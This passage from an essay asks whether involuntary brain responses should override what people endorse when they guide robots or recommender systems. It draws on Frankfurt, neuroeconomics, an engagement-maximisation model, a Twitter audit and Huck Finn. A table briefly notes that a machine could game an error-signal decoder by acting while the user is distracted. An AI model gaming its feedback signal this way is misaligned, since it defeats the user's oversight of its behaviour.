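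In 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge produced the opposite effect by injecting amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, into rats' nucleus accumbens. The rats then worked much harder for sugar when a cue for it appeared, but did not show more signs of enjoying it.

Robinson and Berridge explain addiction in a similar way. Repeated use of a drug makes the wanting system more sensitive to anything associated with it, so people may crave the drug even when it gives them little pleasure and they have firmly decided to give it up. A robot arm that used a signal of wanting as its reward might keep bringing the biscuit tin to someone who no longer enjoys the biscuits and has asked it to stop.

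The separation between wanting and pleasure is clearest in rats, whose facial expressions are an indirect measure of pleasure. In 2019, Laura Ferreri and colleagues found that people enjoyed music more after taking a drug that raises dopamine levels and less after taking one that blocks dopamine. Dopamine may therefore contribute to some human pleasures as well as to wanting.

The ErrP raises the same issue, although it doesn't measure wanting. *Slip or fallacy* describes a theory by Holroyd and Coles in which the early negative wave is a learning signal that the brain uses to improve its performance. Even if they are right, a signal useful for learning need not match what a person enjoys, let alone what they would endorse.

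| Source | What it measures | When | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error response (ErrP) | A mixture of surprise, mismatch with a standard and possibly dislike | Usually within half a second of the event | Anything the person didn't see or notice, delayed effects, and reasons learned later | A machine can act while the user is busy or change its behaviour gradually. A user can look away or concentrate on something else. |
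| fMRI value signal | Activity that follows the value of some kinds of options | Over several seconds, while the person considers an option | Possibly whole kinds of value, such as that of environmental projects | People could interfere with the scan, especially if they stop believing that it works |
| Considered judgment | What the person endorses after weighing reasons | From seconds to months later | The exact moment of a mistake, small differences, and reasons the person can't put into words | People can lie, and others can mislead them about the facts or about their own earlier choices |

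## Should an involuntary response ever outrank what a person endorses?

A user tells the robotic arm that the close route is fine, but the decoder keeps detecting an error response in the user's brain when the arm takes it. Better decoding wouldn't settle whether the arm should follow the user's words or the brain response, because that depends on how much authority each deserves.

### Desires a person does not stand behind

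The best-known philosophical case for giving priority to what a person endorses comes from Harry Frankfurt. In a 1971 article, he argued that people, apparently unlike other animals, have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. A smoker can crave a cigarette but want to act on a desire not to smoke.

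Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates it and struggles against it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. When the first addict gives in, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him, but the wanton can't, because he never took sides. So a desire is a person's own because the person sides with it, however strong or weak it is.

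A user who has looked at the accident record, decided that the close route is safe and still tenses up at each near miss resembles the unwilling addict. If the arm obeyed that reaction, it would be acting on a part of the user that the user has rejected. Many error responses don't even involve a conflicting desire, because they reflect only surprise at a rare event. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) says that taking ourselves seriously means refusing to accept ourselves "just as we come".

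Pomona College course notes on Frankfurt's 1971 article raise two difficulties. First, people can also have desires about their second-order desires, so it is unclear why the ranking should stop at the second order. Second, a second-order desire may not always be what the person really wants. Someone raised to be ashamed of a harmless desire might be freer if they acted on it. We can use Frankfurt's account to determine which desires a person identifies with, but not whether the person is right to identify with them.

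### Can brain data overturn a choice?

Economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they argue that people's choices are the only evidence for testing an economic theory. Pesendorfer's slides for a talk, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, give two reasons why brain data can't overturn this evidence.

One argument is that economic models make no claims about the brain, so no finding about the brain can refute them. Neuroscientists may explain why people avoid risks by pointing to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, but economists who call someone risk averse mean only that the person's choices fit a curve of a certain shape. A post on Econlib (2006) accepts this reasoning, since a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but argues that evidence about the mind always matters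 to economics and evidence about the brain sometimes does.

The second reason is that economists define a person's welfare by what the person would choose. A definition can't be false. Someone could propose a better one, but Pesendorfer says neuroscientists haven't. If a user picks the wide route whenever they can choose, a calm EEG during close trips doesn't show that they secretly prefer the close route.

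Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists study broken pots to learn how people lived, not just to learn about pots. Choices can likewise be evidence of preferences without being all there is to a preference, and a science can add new kinds of evidence as its instruments improve. Dietrich and List also oppose replacing talk of beliefs and desires with talk of brain processes. On their view, an engineer may treat an error response as evidence of what the user prefers, but the preference is a fact about the user's mind, and the response can be misleading evidence of it.

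Frankfurt and the two economists both deny authority to a reflex, but Frankfurt gives it to what a person endorses and the economists give it to what a person chooses. The unwilling addict, who keeps buying the drug, prefers it by the economists' standard but not by Frankfurt's. A robot that learned only from its user's choices would keep serving the addict's craving.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) argue in *Neuroeconomics* that choices are a poor standard for a related reason. Economic models describe decisions that more thought would not change, but people make many decisions before reaching that point. In one experiment they describe, people memorised a number and then walked past a table where they could take cake or fruit salad. Among those remembering seven digits, 59% took the cake, compared with 37% of those remembering two. Remembering digits presumably doesn't change how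 much anyone values cake, so at least some of these choices are weak evidence of what the person would want with a clear head.

They also argue that if people can want what they don't like, as Berridge's research suggests, giving people what they choose may not make them better off. Welfare should presumably depend on liking, and economists would need a way to measure it that avoids "an oppressive paternalism".

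This is a strong argument against relying on choices alone, but it doesn't justify relying on reflexes. Camerer and colleagues themselves discuss phobias, in which a person can't face something they know to be harmless. People pay for therapy and take drugs to get rid of such fears, so a machine that put a phobia ahead of the person's own judgment would be working against their treatment.

### Using brain data to decide which choices to trust

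Economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a compromise that keeps choice as the standard but allows people's choices to conflict. They describe each decision by the options available and by an "ancillary condition", a circumstance that may sway the choice but shouldn't matter when judging the outcome, such as how many digits the person is holding in memory. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the condition.

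Suppose the arm has three routes: wide, close, and a reckless one that clips the glass. The user picks the wide route over the close one when rested, but the close one when distracted. They never pick the reckless route. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the wide and close routes are both better than the reckless one, but neither is better than the other because the user's choices conflict.

Other evidence can then show that some choices were mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Stepping in front of a car by mistake doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit. If researchers found that the distracted user had not noticed the glass, they could set those choices aside, and the wide route would rank higher. Brain recordings might help by showing, for instance, that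 a person's attention was elsewhere. They would then help decide which choices count, but the ranking would still be based on the remaining choices.

One drawback of the framework is that someone must decide which circumstances are irrelevant. A user who picked the close route because they were in a hurry, for example, may have had a good reason. The framework can also leave many options unranked. Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, says that brain research's potential to contribute to economics is "frequently overstated" but real.

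### What happens when a platform trusts impulses

Social media companies have already tried learning from quick reactions on a large scale. Their ranking algorithms predict what a user will click on, share or linger over, and show more of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can go wrong even if the company only wants its users to be happy.

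They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

In their model, a user consists of two decision-makers, an impulsive system 1 and a system 2 that thinks ahead. After each post, system 1 moves on to the next with probability *p*, which the researchers call the content's moreishness. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. After each post, system 2 remains interested with probability *q*, and once it loses interest it gains nothing from further posts. Each post is worth *v* on average while the interest lasts. Reading it means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

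A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the user reads 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. In the second, the user has had enough, but system 1 scrolls through another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, each of which costs *W*. The average value of a visit to system 2 is

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*),

and the average length of a visit is

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

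If *S* would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away. The platform can observe *T* but not *S*. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform makes its content increasingly moreish.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts read per visit | Value of the visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because the user has quit | 0 |

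Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, visits get longer as they become less valuable to the user, until the user abruptly quits. The content that produces the longest visits is therefore worth nothing to the user.

Long visits can also be a good sign. If the platform had left *p* at 0 and raised *q* to 8/9, the average visit would also have lasted 9 posts, but it would have been worth 9 to the user instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by session length. Moreishness isn't always bad either. If more moreish posts are also more valuable, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, the user does best at a moreishness of 0.5. A platform that maximises engagement would raise it to about 0.9, where the visit is again worth nothing to the user.

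Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's actual preferences are the considered ones of system 2. Their model therefore shows what goes wrong if considered preferences matter most, but it can't establish that they do. They suggest collecting other data about how content affects users. Even a small amount could help a platform distinguish content that users value from content they merely find hard to resist.

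### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each person, they gathered the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

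The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied.

| What participants rated | Difference under the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed | +0.22 |
| Political one-sidedness | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
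| How readers felt about their opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| How readers felt about their own side afterwards | +0.08 |

Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm picks their tweets. Judged by their behaviour, users prefer it. But when Milli and colleagues asked, participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. The researchers had also predicted that the algorithm would leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since this should bring them back to the site. People did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

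Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the tweets each person said they valued most. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile to opponents. But it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the reader's existing views, which would mean that asking people introduces its own bias. Rating one tweet after another also involves little reflection, so the audit compares one quick judgment with another. It still shows that a moment's deliberation can give a different answer from a click.

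Like the platform, a robot trained on error responses observes a signal but not how much the user values what happened. The robot may be even worse off, because a person can at least try to stop scrolling but can't decide to stop producing an error response.

### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

So far, the considered judgment has been wiser than the involuntary response. Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* contains the standard example of the opposite. Huck, a boy from slaveholding Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets out to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaways ask about the man on the raft, Huck can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong.

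In a 1974 article, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy fortunately wins. He contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who praised SS men for overcoming their natural reluctance to kill. Bennett recommends checking one's principles against sympathy and being willing to revise them, but he doesn't conclude that people should always follow their feelings, which can also be mistaken.

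Huck is a problem for anyone who thinks endorsement should always outrank an involuntary response. He doesn't identify with his sympathy, and he wishes he could do what he thinks is right. By Frankfurt's test, the sympathy is a force other than his own. A machine that acted only on what Huck endorsed would have handed Jim over.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit because the reason he doesn't turn Jim in is also the reason it would be wrong to. Through talking with Jim on the raft, Huck has come to see him as a person much like himself, though he can't put this into a moral theory. A boy who kept quiet only because strangers made him nervous would deserve no credit for doing the same thing.

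Arpaly makes a similar point about preferences. In one of her examples, Emily firmly believes that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but she becomes restless and sad because of facts about the programme that make it wrong for her. When she quits on impulse, she acts against her best judgment, though Arpaly argues that she may be acting more rationally than if she had stayed. A person's best judgment is only one of their beliefs, and it can overlook reasons that their feelings respond to.

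Both examples defend feelings that respond to good reasons. That Huck and Emily couldn't help having these feelings adds nothing to the defence.

The bioethicist Leon Kass comes closer to defending a gut reaction in itself. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning, he says that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason can't fully put into words. He admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them.

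The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replies in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is an especially bad guide because it is a fear of contamination, which people have often directed at groups such as Jews, women and gay men to treat them as less than human. She thinks anger is different because it involves the thought that someone has done harm, which other people can examine and dispute.

Kass gives no way to tell wise repugnance from unwise repugnance except to look for the reasons behind it. If we find good reasons, we can rely on those. He could fairly reply that the feeling often comes first, and that without it nobody would have looked for reasons. This is a good argument for investigating a reaction, but it doesn't justify obeying the reaction before investigating it.

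### Could surprise respond to a reason?

Whether a response tracks a reason depends on what makes it change. If Huck's reluctance to turn Jim in tracked a reason, it should have disappeared had he learned that Jim was only pretending to be a runaway and wanted to be handed over as a joke. It should not have changed just because turning in runaways became more common.

A surprise signal is a poor guide to whether an action is right, because it varies with how common the action is and not with the reasons for it. In Huckleberry Finn's Missouri, people expected a runaway slave to be turned in, and a white boy who lied to protect one was a rare exception. A machine that detected surprise in the townspeople's brains and treated it as disapproval would have favored turning in the runaway.

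A signal of mismatch with a standard would do little better. Huck had learned since childhood that helping a runaway was wrong, so his own lie broke the rule he accepted, and any error response in his brain might well have been to the lie. Evaluation is the only one of the four quantities an error response could reflect that would have supported helping Jim. The experiments give the clearest support to the other three, alone or mixed together, so Huck's example lends very little authority to a decoder that detects error responses.

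Surprise can still be a useful warning about an endorsement. Suppose the user approved the close route while imagining ten centimetres of clearance, and is surprised when the arm passes at two. The surprise suggests that they approved something other than what the arm is doing, though it doesn't show that they object, so it makes sense to ask them again.

### Signals that people cannot withhold

People who give feedback with a button choose each time whether to press it, but people wearing electrodes choose only once, when they put them on. After that, they can't keep a particular reaction to themselves unless they disguise it with a trick, such as the secret toe movements that defeated a lie detector. Their consent therefore has to cover in advance what the system will infer, who will see the results, and how they can switch it off.

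The same recordings can also contain information unrelated to a robot's mistakes. In 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed people pictures and numbers while they wore a cheap EEG headset made for gaming. From responses such as the P300, the researchers could guess private facts, including details of people's banks, better than chance. They estimated that the recordings reduced uncertainty about these facts by about 15% to 40%. A user who agrees to let the arm detect perceived errors has not agreed to reveal private facts, so the system should discard the raw recording once the decoder has processed it.

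Letting a machine detect an involuntary response is different from giving that response priority over what the user says. A user might welcome a robotic arm that detects when they are startled and still expect it to follow their instructions.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. An explanatory passage in the Act lists surprise as an emotion, along with anger and happiness, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A company could argue that a decoder that reports only "perceived an error" infers no emotion, but this would be harder to argue if the company advertised the decoder as a way to learn what workers dislike.

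An emergency stop in a factory might fall under the safety exception. But the European Commission interprets safety in its guidelines as protecting life and health, not property, so saving a wine glass wouldn't qualify. The ban also doesn't cover people using a robot in their own homes, although it could cover a paid carer who works there.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It is not legally binding and covers both homes and workplaces. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, advises against non-therapeutic use on children, and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or build profiles of their staff.

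Neither text settles how much influence a response should have once a person has properly consented.

### Stopping, asking and teaching

A signal could stop a machine's action, prompt the machine to ask the user a question, or steer what it learns. The damage from a mistake differs in each case. A needless stop lasts a few seconds, and the user can see it happen. A needless question is a nuisance, but the user still decides. If the machine learns the wrong lesson, its behavior changes on thousands of later trips, and the user may never find out why.

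False alarms would be common. Suppose the user would object to one trip in 100, and the decoder flags an error on 80% of those trips and on 20% of the others. In 1,000 trips, it would correctly flag 8 of the 10 bad ones and raise 198 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

Stopping at every alarm would still make sense if a bad trip did more than about 25 times as much harm as a needless stop. An arm carrying boiling water past a child easily meets this condition, but one carrying a cup past a cheap glass may not.

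If the arm asked the user about every alarm, it would ask 206 times in 1,000 trips, and most people would switch it off. It could instead wait for alarms on three similar trips. If the false alarms were independent, the chance that the user really objected would be about 39%, which is high enough to justify a question. But a decoder that reacts to anything unfamiliar will make the same mistake on all three trips.

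The same applies to teaching, where random mistakes average out over many trips but a consistent bias towards the familiar does not.

People can also give a signal more power in advance. A user who knows they are too polite to complain could tell the arm to go wider whenever it detects an error response, even if they say everything is fine. The error response would then outrank what the user says at the time, but only because the user endorsed the arrangement. For the same reason, the user must be able to end it, perhaps after a day's delay so that they can't cancel it out of politeness.

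Without such an arrangement, the three powers seem appropriate in different situations.

| Situation | Stop an action? | Prompt a question? | Steer learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden danger | Yes, if stopping is safe | Yes, after the stop | Only if the user confirms |
| A person who cannot speak | Yes | Yes, and first of all | Provisionally, with checks |
| A person under pressure to approve | For safety only | Only in private | No |
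| A flinch that its owner disowns | No, unless there is real danger | Rarely | No |

When the arm swings towards someone's hand, they have no time to form a considered judgment, but if they did, they would almost certainly want the arm to stop. The reflex conflicts with their earlier approval of the arm's plan, but probably not with anything they would endorse now. So the response may override the plan for a few seconds. Stopping must be safe, however, since an arm that freezes while holding a pan over a flame may cause a fire. The signal must also arrive in time, and the signals from people watching the surgical robot might come too late.

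A missing response should never cancel another safeguard, because the person may just be busy or used to the danger. After a stop, the arm can ask the person whether to continue. It should learn from the event only if they confirm that something was wrong, because they may simply have been startled.

For some people with severe paralysis, an error response may be one of the few signals available. The response doesn't have to outrank an endorsement, because they have no easy way to give one. But many people who can't speak can still answer questions with eye movements or brain signals, as in the Freiburg experiment. An answer is closer to an endorsement than a reaction to a passing cup is, so the arm should try asking first.

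If asking doesn't work, learning from error responses may be better than ignoring the user's reactions. The arm should make both routes equally familiar before comparing them, so that rarity doesn't decide the result. It should infer nothing from the lack of a response, and people who know the user should periodically check what it has learned.

A warehouse worker tells her manager that the robot's new speed is fine because she is afraid for her job, but her brain produces an error response whenever the robot passes her. This isn't a case of an involuntary response outranking what a person endorses, though it looks like the best candidate, because she never endorsed what she told her manager.

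Acting on the response carelessly would still be wrong. She said yes to protect herself, and a manager who can read the decoder learns what she tried to hide. If she is the only person wearing electrodes, even a robot that learns to slow down around her reveals it. The response could stop the robot when she is in danger, or prompt a question from someone who has no power over her. An anonymous survey would serve the second purpose without electrodes.

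Conversely, after a month she may have got used to the speed and produce little response. A manager who trusts the decoder could then present this as proof that she doesn't mind.

Suppose the arm serves drinks at a party, and the host's brain responds whenever it comes close to a Black guest. The host sincerely rejects racism and would be horrified to learn of this response. Camerer and colleagues point out that people can't observe the processes that produce such biases, so they often deny having them and don't try to correct them. In one experiment they cite, job applications with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with typically Black names.

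If the response could stop the arm, the arm would pause in front of some guests and not others. If it could steer learning, the arm would gradually start to avoid those guests without being instructed to, acting on a prejudice that the host rejects. Asking the host seems better, since they might want to know about the bias. But the host may only have been surprised, and it would be reckless to accuse someone of racism based on a decoder that is often wrong.

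The host is uncomfortably similar to Huck Finn, since both have a reaction they can't help and think is wrong. Huck's reaction is the better guide because of two facts that the EEG doesn't record: Jim is a person whom slavery would harm, and the guest has done nothing to warrant the host's reaction.
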